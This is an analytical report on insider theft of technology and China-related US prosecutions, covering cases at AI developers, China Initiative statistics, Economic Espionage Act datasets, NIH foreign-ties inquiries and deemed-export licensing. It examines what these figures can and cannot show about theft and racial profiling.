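A US citizen took part in one of the few Silicon Valley cases in which prosecutors proved that information reached a foreign government, though the case involved Twitter, which was not an AI developer. Ahmad Abouammo, an American, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi, gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among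 other counts. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested.

The Abouammo case involved information about people, not technology, so it does not count as technology leakage, but it shows how a foreign government can recruit inside a technology company. Prosecutors accused Abouammo of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A government can use money to recruit an employee of any nationality, but it can threaten an employee's parents only if it can reach them.

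Americans have also been charged in cases about smuggling AI hardware. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. None of them is accused of stealing from an employer, and a developer's staff rules would not have applied to them. A dataset of "AI technology cases involving China" would probably still include them.

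### What exposed the cases

The table covers the six cases at AI developers or between a developer and a rival. Everything in it is an allegation except Ding's theft convictions.

| Case | Alleged beneficiary | Legal result | Level | What exposed it | Rule most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Himself and his Chinese start-up | Convicted of theft; espionage counts thrown out; appealing | (c) | Monitoring, then news of his pitch to investors | Access control |
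| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Not established | Charged with eavesdropping; pleaded not guilty | (c) | Routine check of a room, then AI and cameras | Access control |
| Three chip engineers, Google and others | Not established | Charged with theft and obstruction | (c) | Monitoring | Access control; export licence for one at most |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Himself or OpenAI | Civil suit; temporary limits on his work | (c) | Review of security logs | Access control |
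| Tang Tan, Apple to OpenAI | OpenAI | Civil suit; OpenAI denies it | (c) | Documents exchanged in the lawsuit | Access control; checks on departure |
| Former employee, OpenAI to Apple | Apple | Counterclaim | (c) | Not reported | Access control; checks on departure |

Employers' own security work exposed four of the six cases. Apple sued before it knew the full extent of what it now alleges. It says it uncovered the 481 secrets through expedited discovery, the early exchange of evidence that a court can order (Clough, 2026, *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*). No case came to light through an export-licence application, a disclosure form or a background check.

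Written assurances worked poorly in these cases. Ding signed one and then downloaded the files to his own computer, and one of the chip engineers allegedly signed a false one. Disclosure forms rely on the same kind of assurance, and staff fill them out when the company has even less reason to doubt their answers.

Monitoring caught people only after they had taken something, and Ding's first uploads went unnoticed for more than a year and a half. Unless someone checks the logs quickly or the system blocks the transfer, monitoring is better at preserving evidence for a prosecution than at preventing theft.

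### How far six cases can take the argument

The six cases are enough to disprove the general claim that export rules for foreign staff cover the people likely to steal. Those rules apply only to foreign persons, which excludes green-card holders. Ding had a green card, and so does Alfozan, against whom there are only allegations. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also covered only foreign persons, so it would not have applied to either man if he had worked there.

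These six cases are too few to estimate how often anything happens. If vetting and licence checks exposed 40% of insider thefts, there would still be about a 5% chance that they exposed none in a random sample of six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). So even if these cases were a random sample, the checks could still matter a good deal, and the sample is far from random.

The table's largest distortion is that it omits the thefts that security rules prevent. If a background check turns away a would-be thief, or a licence condition keeps her away from a chip design, she never appears in the table. Thefts stopped by access controls are also missing, but the company could usually count and publish the blocked attempts from its records, whereas it has no record of what a rejected applicant would have done.

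Undetected thefts can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Imagine 20 thefts, ten by people who copy files and ten by people who remember what they learned. Monitoring catches six of the copiers and nobody else. An outsider would see six cases, all exposed by monitoring, and might conclude that it works almost perfectly, when it had missed 70% of the thefts. Every case in the table stands at (c) because companies can see files leave their systems but can't see the handover to a foreign government.

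Given how long Google took to find Ding's uploads, some thefts from 2025 and 2026 have probably not come to light yet. The table is therefore probably least complete for the years when the models became most valuable.

None of the six cases involves an allegation that someone took model weights. Developers may guard weights more closely than other files, or very few people may have tried to take them. A skilled intelligence service may also have copied them without being noticed, as some security consultants believe. The six cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

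Whether a theft becomes public also depends on the kind of case. A company can sue a rival for commercial reasons, and the complaint is then public. If it suspects a foreign theft, it may report it to the FBI, where the case can stay secret for years, or it may say nothing to avoid frightening investors. Prosecutors, however, have good reason to publicise cases with a foreign connection. The cases that reach the news are therefore a poor guide to how insider theft divides between foreign governments, competitors and people acting for themselves.

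## How many prosecutions alleged theft of technology

About a quarter of the cases in the US Justice Department's China Initiative included a charge of stealing trade secrets, and about a tenth included the more serious charge of economic espionage. The others alleged anything from hacking and illegal exports to an undeclared post at a Chinese university. These shares are based on 77 cases, far more than the six known at AI developers. But prosecutors can charge only thefts that have been discovered and that they expect to prove, so the shares are a better measure of their caseload than of theft itself.

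### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China. The Department of Justice (2021) also wanted a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China might co-opt into transferring technology. It considered universities especially vulnerable because they are open and depend on international exchange, according to an official text reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute.

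John Demers, who led the initiative, told the US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors in each district) that one case each would be great and two would be very impressive. Carol Lam, a former US attorney in San Diego, quotes him in a commentary published with Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021). She argues that prosecutors usually see more potential cases than they can bring and choose the strongest, whereas a campaign commits them to a result before they have the evidence. She recalls that after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, task forces meant to punish large bank frauds found them hard to prove and counted small thefts by bank tellers instead.

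The China Initiative changed in a similar way. None of its 2018 cases concerned research integrity, but 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020 did, according to a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. An undeclared post is much easier to prove than a theft, because the scientist has signed the form and the foreign university may well advertise the appointment.

Matt Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022, after an internal review and accusations of racial profiling, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, and he kept the pending cases against academics but set a higher standard for new ones. PBS's *U.S. drops name of Trump's China Initiative after criticism* reported that prosecutors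 would still pursue grant fraud if they had evidence of malicious intent, serious fraud and a connection to economic and national security. The National Security Division in Washington would supervise these cases, and some would end in civil or administrative penalties.

Some members of Congress have tried to revive the programme. A House committee directed the department to re-establish an office against Chinese espionage in business and academia, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers, Chu and Hirono, that quotes the directive and opposes it. Congress left the directive out of the final spending bill in January 2026, according to *Community Victory* (2026) by the Asian American Scholar Forum, which had campaigned against it. A separate House bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), would create a "CCP Initiative" in the same division.

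### The 77 cases

The Justice Department never defined what made a prosecution part of the China Initiative. Its press office described the online list as cases "with a nexus to the PRC". Three reporters at MIT Technology Review, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, therefore had to decide for themselves which cases to count. In The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, an interview with two of them, Aloe says she started with the press releases on the department's web page, identified the case each one concerned, and compared it with the federal court records. She then added cases that officials had publicly linked to the initiative but that were missing from the page. The resulting list has 77 cases against 148 people and companies, and Aloe says it is incomplete.

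One case on the official page, which puzzled a former senior official, concerned a man who had financed a turtle-smuggling ring between New York and Hong Kong. After the reporters sent questions, the department removed 17 cases with 39 defendants from the page and added two cases with five defendants. It called this routine updating, but the deleted cases included that of Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor whom a judge had acquitted. A count from the shortened page would give a different share of theft cases. If none of the 17 deleted cases included a theft charge, removing them from the database too would raise that share from 25% to 32% (19 of 60).

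The page was still a mixture after these deletions. Of its 15 entries dated 2021, five concerned trade-secret theft, two of them about the same case against a married couple. Four entries concerned academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese ties, three concerned illegal exports, two concerned hacking, and one concerned bank fraud by a Huawei executive. One of the hacking entries described an operation to remove malicious code from American computers rather than a prosecution.

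The database gives several answers to the question of what share of cases involved theft or ended in conviction, depending on what goes on the bottom of the fraction:

| What is counted, as of December 2021 | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with any charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 of 77 | 25% |
| Cases with a charge of economic espionage | 8 of 77 | 10% |
| Cases with a charge of trade-secret theft only | 11 of 77 | 14% |
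| Research-integrity cases | 23 of 77 | 30% |
| Researchers accused of improper access or smuggling | 2 of 22 | 9% |
| Defendants convicted, out of everyone charged | 40 of 148 | 27% |
| Defendants convicted, out of those whose cases had ended | 40 of 53 | 75% |
| Research-integrity cases that ended in conviction, out of those that had ended | 6 of 14 | 43% |

For the whole initiative, the most useful single figure is 25% (19 of 77 cases). It can overstate theft by employees, because a charge is only an accusation and some of the 19 cases involved failed attempts or hackers who never worked for the victim. It can also understate the loss of technology, which can leave in cases without an Economic Espionage Act charge. At least 35 of the 77 cases were neither Economic Espionage Act cases nor research-integrity cases. Some of these involved smuggling restricted goods, such as power amplifiers,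 out of the country without any employee betraying an employer.

For researchers, the share falls to 9%. Prosecutors accused only two of the 22 of improper access or smuggling, and they dropped those charges. There is one fewer researcher than the 23 research-integrity cases, possibly because the official list included a civil settlement with the Van Andel Research Institute that named no individual defendant. The institute paid $5.5 million over undisclosed Chinese grants to two of its researchers. The same person may also appear in two cases, or one count may be wrong. The difference does not affect the share, since two of 23 is also 9%.

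A dropped charge does not always mean that nothing was taken, as the case of Zaosong Zheng shows. Agents arrested Zheng, a Chinese researcher at a Boston hospital, at the airport with 21 vials of biological material that he was allegedly trying to smuggle to China. He pleaded guilty only to making false statements, and the judge sentenced him to time served. A dataset that classifies cases by conviction would put his at (a) on the four-level scale, no technology at issue, although the alleged facts fit (c) because the material had left the hospital.

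The conviction rate was 27% across all 148 defendants but 75% among the 53 whose cases had ended. Aloe says many of the other 95 cases had barely moved after the indictment, mostly because the defendants were outside the United States, and American courts very rarely try people in their absence. In the interview, the host compared the 27% rate with a rate of about 91% for espionage cases between 1997 and 2016. The 75% rate is a fairer comparison and is still noticeably lower, though it may be a little high because guilty pleas tend to finish sooner than contested trials.

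### Professors after 2021

Several of the best-known research-integrity cases ended after the database appeared. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, over false statements about a Chinese talent programme and related tax offences. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after acknowledging that he had not been required to disclose the affiliations in question, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas and Zhengdong Cheng of Texas A&M pleaded guilty. Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas avoided prison, and in July 2024 an appeals court reversed his one remaining conviction.

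If these five cases were among the nine still open in December 2021, the conviction rate for research-integrity cases rises from six of 14 to nine of 19, or 47%. Prosecutors would still have lost or dropped about half of the cases that were supposed to be easier to prove.

Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, gives a much higher conviction rate. She examined the court files of 11 professors and found that eight had been convicted on at least one charge. Judges or prosecutors had ended the cases of the other three: Hu, Chen and Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist. The difference comes largely from her sample, which consisted of prominent professors at major research universities and included Xi, who was arrested in 2015, before the initiative began. Her eight must include Lin Yang of the University of Florida. The Justice Department said in November 2021 that he had left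 for China in 2019 and not returned, so he was either convicted later or miscounted. Without Tao, at most seven of the 11 have a conviction.

More importantly, Rowe found that prosecutors charged none of the 11 professors with economic espionage. They mostly brought charges of wire fraud, tax fraud and failure to disclose foreign funding. A judge who gave one of the professors a lighter sentence remarked that it was not an espionage case, regardless of what the Justice Department had believed. Most of the accused professors were convicted, but the convictions don't show whether any technology left the laboratory.

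Xi's case did concern technology. Prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China the blueprints of a pocket heater, a device he had licensed under a non-disclosure agreement. The case collapsed because the drawings were of a different, publicly available device. By then, FBI agents had arrested him at home and held his wife and daughters at gunpoint, and the university had suspended him.

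Rowe thinks that closer consultation with the university could have prevented this mistake. In company cases, the firm that owns the secret usually reports the theft and can explain what is secret about the files. In the academic cases, federal agencies such as the National Institutes of Health seem to have been the ones to raise concerns. An AI developer could quickly tell the FBI whether a file was confidential, which makes an error like the one in Xi's case less likely. But the company would have a commercial reason to claim that as much as possible is secret.

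### Thefts of trade secrets, 1996 to 2020

Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, studied a different set of cases with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. They collected every available prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020, which came to 190 cases and 276 defendants. All of the cases alleged theft or attempted theft of a trade secret, because that is what the act punishes. The dataset therefore can't show what share of all China-related cases involved theft, though it can show who the alleged thieves were working for.

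Prosecutors alleged that 46% of the defendants had stolen for a person or organisation in China and 42% for an American one, often a new employer or the defendant's own start-up. The remaining 12% were linked to other countries, including 1% linked to Russia. Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), found 34% for Chinese beneficiaries and 48% for American ones in a random sample of 136 cases from 1997 to 2015, so the Chinese share has probably grown. The disputes between xAI and a departing engineer and between Apple and OpenAI also involve alleged theft for an American business.

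Only 3% of the cases, or about six, concerned secrets from academic or government research institutions. Kim concludes that the China Initiative was looking for spies where it was least likely to find them. The criticism is reasonable, since the programme had announced trade-secret theft as its priority. But academics may still pass on sensitive material that these cases don't capture, because the law protects only secrets whose owners have guarded them, and universities are less likely than companies to guard theirs or to complain when they are taken.

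Kim's dataset is more relevant to AI developers than the China Initiative, because nearly all the victims in the dataset were businesses with secrets to protect. It also shows that prosecutors rarely use the law. Across the whole American economy, they charged an average of 9.7 defendants a year until 2009, 13.1 under President Obama and 16.3 in the first three years of the Trump administration.

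### Signs of profiling in who was charged

The share of defendants with Chinese names rose sharply around 2009. They made up 16% of those charged from 1996 to 2008 (about 19 people) and more than half of those charged over a period of similar length afterwards (about 85 people). The number of defendants with Western names fell from about 79 to 58.

Theft for China may have increased as Chinese companies became serious competitors, or the department may have decided that such theft mattered more. Investigators may also have become quicker to suspect people with Chinese names. Kim acknowledges in an earlier study that the data can't separate these explanations. Extra attention to China would have raised the number of Chinese defendants even if the rate of theft had stayed the same.

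Treatment before trial also differed. Prosecutors sent a summons, rather than making an arrest, to 62% of defendants with Western names and 22% of those with Chinese names. Judges refused bail to 1.6% of defendants with Western names and 8.2% of those with Chinese names. Judges usually refuse bail because of the risk of flight, but of 249 defendants released on bail since 1996, only one fled. He was a Chinese citizen, and 25 other Chinese citizens released on bail did not flee. However, judges may have correctly detained the people most likely to flee, which weakens this evidence.

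Convicted Chinese defendants received an average of 27 months in prison, compared with 12 for convicted defendants with Western names. Kim couldn't control for the value of what they stole, which strongly affects the recommended sentence. If thefts for Chinese firms tended to involve whole product lines and thefts for American firms tended to involve customer lists, the difference in value would explain much of the gap.

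### What a failed prosecution proves

Kim's most widely quoted claim is that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be falsely accused as those with Western names. Kim bases this on finished cases, in which 26% of defendants with Asian names were acquitted, had all charges dropped, or pleaded guilty only to false statements or similar offences that arose from the investigation itself, compared with 11% of those with Western names. The share was about one in three for people with Asian names whom the study counted as US citizens.

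The gap is probably not due to chance. Kim's totals imply roughly 105 finished cases with Asian names and 130 with Western names, and random variation in groups of that size would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. Kim's exclusion of 17 people whom prosecutors had charged publicly while they were abroad matters more. Sixteen of them were of Chinese descent, and the Asian figure would fall to about 22% if all 16 were guilty and rise to about 36% if none were.

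"Falsely accused" is a stronger description than the outcomes support. Kim points out that prosecutors may drop a case because a judge has excluded key evidence. They may also drop one to avoid revealing intelligence in court, which is more likely when the evidence concerns a foreign government. Economic espionage is also harder to prove than ordinary theft, as the partial reversal of Linwei Ding's conviction showed. Of the 31 defendants charged with economic espionage, 81% were of Chinese descent.

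A difference in conviction rates is also an imperfect test of bias, because rates can differ even when prosecutors apply a single standard. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone, regardless of background, whose chance of conviction they put at 70% or more. If most of the Western-named defendants copied files on their way to a local rival, and download logs proved it, juries might convict 90% of them. If the other defendants' cases were less clear and relied on witnesses in Shanghai, juries might convict only 75%.

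Still, one would expect this pattern if prosecutors charged Asian suspects on thinner evidence. Kim's earlier study suggests two ways this could happen without deliberate prejudice. Prosecutors who already have an image of a Chinese spy may read an ambiguous email as proof. Prosecutors may also file charges early because they fear the suspect will leave for a country that won't extradite him. The Xi case fits the first explanation well, though it isn't in the dataset because prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. On balance, the outcome gap is good evidence that prosecutors brought more weak cases against Asian defendants, but weaker evidence about how many of those defendants were innocent.

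Kim inferred race from names because court records do not give it. Several people checked each name and searched online when one was ambiguous, as with Lee and Park. Mistakes in this step would mostly make the gap look smaller than it is. Names also suit a study of profiling, because a name is roughly what a biased investigator would notice first.

Names are weak evidence of citizenship, which the study determined by a much less reliable method. Kim assumed that defendants were American unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign. The department issued press releases for 80% of defendants with Asian names but only 51% of those with Western names, so the study was more likely to miscount foreigners as American if they had Western names. It may also have counted green-card holders as citizens. The dataset therefore can't show how many defendants the export rules for foreign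 staff would have covered.

### The Justice Department's 80% and 60%

The Justice Department justified the initiative by stating that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade-secret cases had at least some connection to China (Department of Justice, 2020). Its website still gave these figures in November 2021. The Washington Times (2020) quoted higher department figures for the period since 2011, more than 90% and more than two-thirds, so the percentages depend heavily on the starting year.

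Both figures give the share of thefts that involved China, while the MIT Technology Review figure gives the share of China Initiative cases that involved theft. Both kinds of figure can be right. For example, if 60 of 100 trade-secret prosecutions were linked to China, a campaign that included those 60 and 180 other cases, about grant forms, exports and unregistered agents, would have a theft share of 25%. It would be a mistake to cite the 60% in defence of the other 180 cases.

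The 60% is also higher than Kim's 46%, partly because the department counted any connection to China, which could include a thief's plan to move there, while Kim counted only defendants who had allegedly stolen for somebody there. The 80% applies to a very small group, since Kim found only 31 people charged with economic espionage in 24 years. By definition, that group excludes everyone who stole for an American company.

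### Lists of spies

Lists compiled by research institutes are longer, but they count different things. CSIS, a Washington research centre, lists 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where it could identify the actor and the purpose, 54% of the incidents sought commercial technology, 29% military technology and 17% information about civilian agencies or politicians. Hackers carried out 46%, which vetting inside a company would not have directly prevented. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49% of incidents and private Chinese citizens in 41%. The remaining 10% involved other people, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials.

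The 224 incidents on the CSIS list are useful for showing how varied Chinese espionage is, but they should not be used as a count of proven thefts. The list leaves out the smuggling of controlled goods and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property, but it includes Ang and Cheng, whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese ties from grant agencies. It also describes Lieber's indictment as one for attempted theft of biological research, although the charges concerned false statements and taxes. CSIS acknowledges that the list is incomplete and more anecdotal than it would like.

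A database from the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, has a similar problem. It covers nearly 1,500 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1990 and 2019. The government was the victim in 83% of instances, and about two-thirds of those were violations of the arms-export law, so roughly 55% of the people listed had broken rules on exporting military items. Some of them certainly harmed national security, but shipping restricted parts to Iran is a different act from copying an employer's designs.

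*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, is the study most relevant to AI developers because it concentrates on employees. It describes staff who leave with secrets, pass them on while still employed, or give other thieves access. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, had access to other companies' formulas for safer drinks-can coatings that companies had spent about $120 million developing. She signed a statement that she had kept nothing, and in the same month photographed the files on her screen to get round the security system. She then took a job at Eastman Chemical, partly to steal more. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

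Her case reached (d), delivery to a foreign company, which is a good reason to take the threat seriously even though so many other cases were about paperwork. But ITIF chose its cases because they involved theft, so they can't show how common theft is. It cites a 2019 press report that 600 recruits of the Thousand Talents Program, China's best-known talent programme, worked for American companies. Its examples of people in the programme who tried to steal secrets include You and an engineer at General Electric, as well as Yu Long of the United Technologies Research Center, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets. These few examples can't show how many of the 600 tried to steal secrets.

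### Thefts that never become cases

Disclosure violations are easier to find than thefts because a grant form is a signed record. A careful thief leaves no such record, and a company that catches one may dismiss them quietly. Theft's share of prosecutions is therefore smaller than its share of wrongdoing, and the gap is probably widest at companies, including AI developers.

Sealed indictments also lower the count, because those cases are missing from every dataset until a judge unseals them. Prosecutors can keep charges secret until they arrest the suspect, and they have good reason to when he is abroad and might not travel if he knew about them. The FBI may also watch a suspected spy for years to learn who his contacts are, and there may never be a trial.

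Prosecutors sometimes charge a lesser offence because they can't prove theft. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Massachusetts who helped lead the China Initiative, still regards it as a success when an academic investigated for passing information to China pleads guilty to tax fraud or false statements, Guo reports. If he is right about some of these people, counting their cases as paperwork offences understates the theft. But even if all 23 research-integrity cases had concealed a real theft, the share of the initiative's cases involving stolen secrets would rise from 25% to only 55% (42 of 77).

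That upper limit is very unlikely. Chen was not required to make the disclosures that prosecutors accused him of omitting, and Hu's university knew about the foreign post he was accused of hiding. Kim also writes in an earlier study that charging people this way is fair only if the suspicion is correct. An innocent scientist who misremembers a date in an FBI interview can end up with a criminal record solely because of the investigation.

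Publicity has the opposite effect, making Chinese theft look more dominant than it is. People with Asian names make up 48% of the Asian- and Western-named defendants in Kim's dataset, which is based on court records, but they would have made up 60% if it had been based on press releases. News-based lists such as CSIS's probably have some of this bias too.

Investigations far outnumber charges. In January 2022, Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese theft of information and technology and was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). At that rate, the FBI would have opened about 2,200 cases during the three years in which prosecutors charged 148 defendants, or roughly 15 cases for each defendant.

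The low ratio could mean that the FBI is investigating many innocent people, or that it is finding many thefts it can't take to court. Some investigations concern hackers in China whom no American officer can arrest, and several may concern the same group. Lam notes that agents need very little evidence to open a file, so the number of investigations partly reflects how hard the bureau was looking. Because the FBI does not publish the results, outsiders can't tell how many of the 2,000 investigations confirmed a theft and how many found nothing. Some scientists also lost their jobs without being charged, and they appear only in the records of universities and grant agencies.

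## Grant-agency investigations and export-licence records

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, has contacted employers about the foreign ties of 273 scientists since 2018. Three of those cases led to convictions, but 122 of the scientists resigned or lost their jobs, so counting only prosecutions would leave out nearly all of this enforcement.

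### The NIH inquiries

NIH asks a university or hospital to explain a post, grant or payment that one of its scientists seems to have left off a grant application. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) has the latest counts. By 12 June 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had taken 273 cases to the employer. One scientist can appear in several rows of the summary's table.

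| Finding or outcome | Scientists | Share of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent-programme award | 140 | 51% |
| Undisclosed shares, patent or other significant financial interest | 54 | 20% |
| No violation found | 10 | 4% |
| Dismissed or resigned | 122 | 45% |
| Excluded from NIH grants by the employer | 57 | 21% |
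| Removed from peer review | 214 | 78% |
| Review still open | 26 | 10% |

Every violation in these counts is a scientist's failure to disclose something. NIH gives no figures for diverted data, breached peer review or lost technology, so nobody outside the agency can say how many of the 273 cases involved any of them. As a sanction, NIH stopped using 214 people to judge other scientists' applications, but their removal from peer review does not show that they leaked any. The undisclosed patents come closest to lost technology, because a patent may cover work that NIH paid for, but NIH counts them together with shares and other financial interests.

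In 2021 NIH described a scientist who sent confidential grant applications to scientists in China after signing a promise not to share them. A grant application can contain another laboratory's best unpublished ideas, so this case belongs at or near (d) on the four-level scale, delivery to a foreign company or government. *NIH continues to investigate scientists' foreign ties*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reports that NIH listed peer-review violations as a separate category in a June 2020 analysis. The 2026 counts omit that category.

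Besides Charles Lieber, the people convicted were Xiao-Jiang Li at Emory, for a tax offence, and Song-Guo Zheng at Ohio State, for lying on grant applications. None of the three was convicted of stealing technology. The government also recovered, or reached agreement to recover, $39.6 million in 55 cases, 49 of them without the Justice Department.

On this evidence, most of the 273 cases fall under (a), meaning no technology was involved. But the way NIH finds cases favours that result. About half (135) began when its staff noticed that grant documents did not match published material. This method will detect a second affiliation listed on a paper, but not unpublished data on a hard drive in someone's luggage.

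### Violation rates and the share linked to China

NIH found at least one serious violation in 236 of the 273 cases, or 86%. In 2020 Frank Wu, a lawyer who was then president of Queens College, asked what the denominator was for such figures, because leaving out cases that NIH closed early raises the rate. Of all 721 scientists, 33% had a confirmed serious violation. The 86% rate is the right one for judging whether NIH had good grounds when it wrote to a university, and the 33% rate is the right one for judging how reliable the original allegations were. Valdez (2025) confirms in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference* that the agency closes most allegations without contacting anyone. Some of the scientists whose cases were closed this way may still have committed minor violations.

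China was the country of concern in 243 cases (89%), and 202 of the scientists (74%) had described themselves as Asian. Valdez and colleagues attribute the racial pattern to China's well-known recruiting efforts. The breakdown by source gives this explanation some support. China accounts for all 53 cases the FBI referred, 89% of those NIH found itself and 82% of those employers reported. If the pattern came only from NIH staff searching for Chinese names, the employers' reports should differ more from NIH's own cases. But the employers' reports are not independent evidence, because universities knew what NIH was looking for and may have checked their Chinese staff first.

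Scientists left their jobs in 54% of the cases that employers reported but only 35% of the cases that NIH found, perhaps because universities have often already decided to dismiss a scientist by the time they report him. The "termination or resignation" category also includes people who chose to leave, possibly for a better post in China. Even so, there were about 40 departures for each conviction, and universities handled them under their own procedures, which can offer much less protection than a trial.

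### Why the number of cases fell

*Has it peaked?* (Mervis, 2020) reports that in June 2020 Michael Lauer, who ran the inquiries, said NIH had learned of 150 cases in the previous 12 months and that he didn't know whether the problem had peaked. The problem had peaked by then. NIH (2024) counted 258 cases by the end of May 2024, so it added only 15 in the next two years.

Valdez told Congress that the employers' share of reports had risen from just over 10% in the early years to more than half, probably because universities now understand the disclosure rules better. This is plausible, since an honest scientist who forgot to list an honorary post can easily add it once someone explains the form. But the government was also looking less hard. NIH contacted employers about 42 FBI referrals in 2018 and 2019 and only 11 since then, and the total has not risen since May 2024. Some scientists may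 also have given up foreign ties they were allowed to keep, which would reduce cases without protecting any secrets.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of academic computer science, is closer to AI but has published less. Its research-security chief, Rebecca Keiser, gave an early count of 16 to 20 disclosure violations since 2018, all but two related to China, according to South China Morning Post's *Vast majority of US research institute disclosure violations related to China*. The foundation reassigned, suspended or ended grants, or made institutions return money. The count is too small and too old to show a trend, and it covers failures to disclose rather than theft of research.

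### Licences to share technology with foreign staff

The Commerce Department's BIS refuses very few of the deemed-export applications it decides. In 2020 it denied three of 482 applications for licences to release technology to Chinese nationals, or 0.6%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

Chinese nationals have been the main group affected. They received 809 of the 1,388 deemed-export licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved in 2016 (58%) and 781 of the 1,406 in 2017 (56%), according to the journalist Wendy Wu in *Casualties of trade war*. BIS publishes separate statistics on these licences, but the latest set on its licensing page covers 2018 to 2022. Deemed-export licences are a small part of the bureau's work. They made up about 846 of its 12,446 applications (7%) in fiscal year 2003, according to the Commerce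 Department's Office of Inspector General.

CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out that applying for a licence is slow and expensive, so companies rarely apply unless they expect approval. A refusal rate of 0.6% therefore does not show that almost any Chinese engineer can get a licence. Engineers whom companies decide not to hire because of the licence never enter the statistics. BIS can also return an application without deciding it. Kendler (2023), then the assistant secretary in charge of licensing, told the Senate that BIS and its partner agencies had denied or returned about 26% of 5,064 applications concerning China in 2022. That total combines goods, software and deemed exports, so the rate for employees alone could be much lower or higher.

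Delaying a licence can have the same effect as refusing it. During a slowdown around 2018, some approvals took six to eight months instead of the usual few weeks, according to Lin in *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*. Unnamed industry insiders said this had affected hundreds of jobs at companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries. Wu describes a Chinese engineer, Xiao Wang, who lost a job at the American unit of the chip-equipment maker ASML before starting it.

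The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process export licences of all kinds in 2025. Whether that is slow is in dispute, partly because each side compares it with a convenient year. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators called it a stark increase from 38 days in 2023. In its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, BIS compares it with 60 days in 2024 and a statutory benchmark of 90, and mentions that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. CSET gives 79 days for the 2022 fiscal year. If these averages are comparable, 2023 was unusually fast and the senators picked the most damaging baseline, but waiting times have still risen by more than half since then.

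None of these averages is for deemed exports alone. The best recent evidence on those is the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey in which 35% of companies cited delays in getting deemed-export licences. The council represents American companies that do business with China, which are more likely than most to need these licences and to want looser rules.

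If the 482 applicants in 2020 had each waited 62 days, they would have waited roughly 82 years in total (482 × 62 ÷ 365), or about 27 years for each of the three refusals. They could do other work in the meantime, and the conditions attached to some approvals may have protected something. But even 27 years per refusal is a generous measure of what the process achieves, because a refusal does not mean that a thief was caught.

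No agency publishes the number of deemed-export applications, approvals, refusals or violations at AI companies. Whether Anthropic applied for a licence for any foreign employee during the June 2026 order has not been made public. An application filed on the order's first day and processed in the 2025 average time would have been decided six weeks after Commerce lifted the order.

### What auditors found

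The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has criticised Commerce's controls on foreign staff for more than 20 years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) recommended improvements, including a programme to check whether companies, universities and agencies obey the security conditions in their licences. In 2011 GAO found that Commerce still had no such programme and was not using existing immigration data to enforce the controls. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) reports that a BIS official later said the bureau had carried out the 2002 recommendations, but the inspector general did not verify this.

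GAO's latest audit of BIS licensing, from June 2025, found that BIS had changed or removed some licence conditions without consulting the departments that review applications with it. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. If so, the changes did little harm, but the other departments had no chance to disagree.

Of these audits, the inspector general's alert is the most important for AI because it concerns advanced chips. When BIS tightened its limits on sending advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it deliberately left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement. Unless another control applied, a company in California could therefore show a Chinese engineer on a work visa a file that it would need a licence to email to Shanghai.

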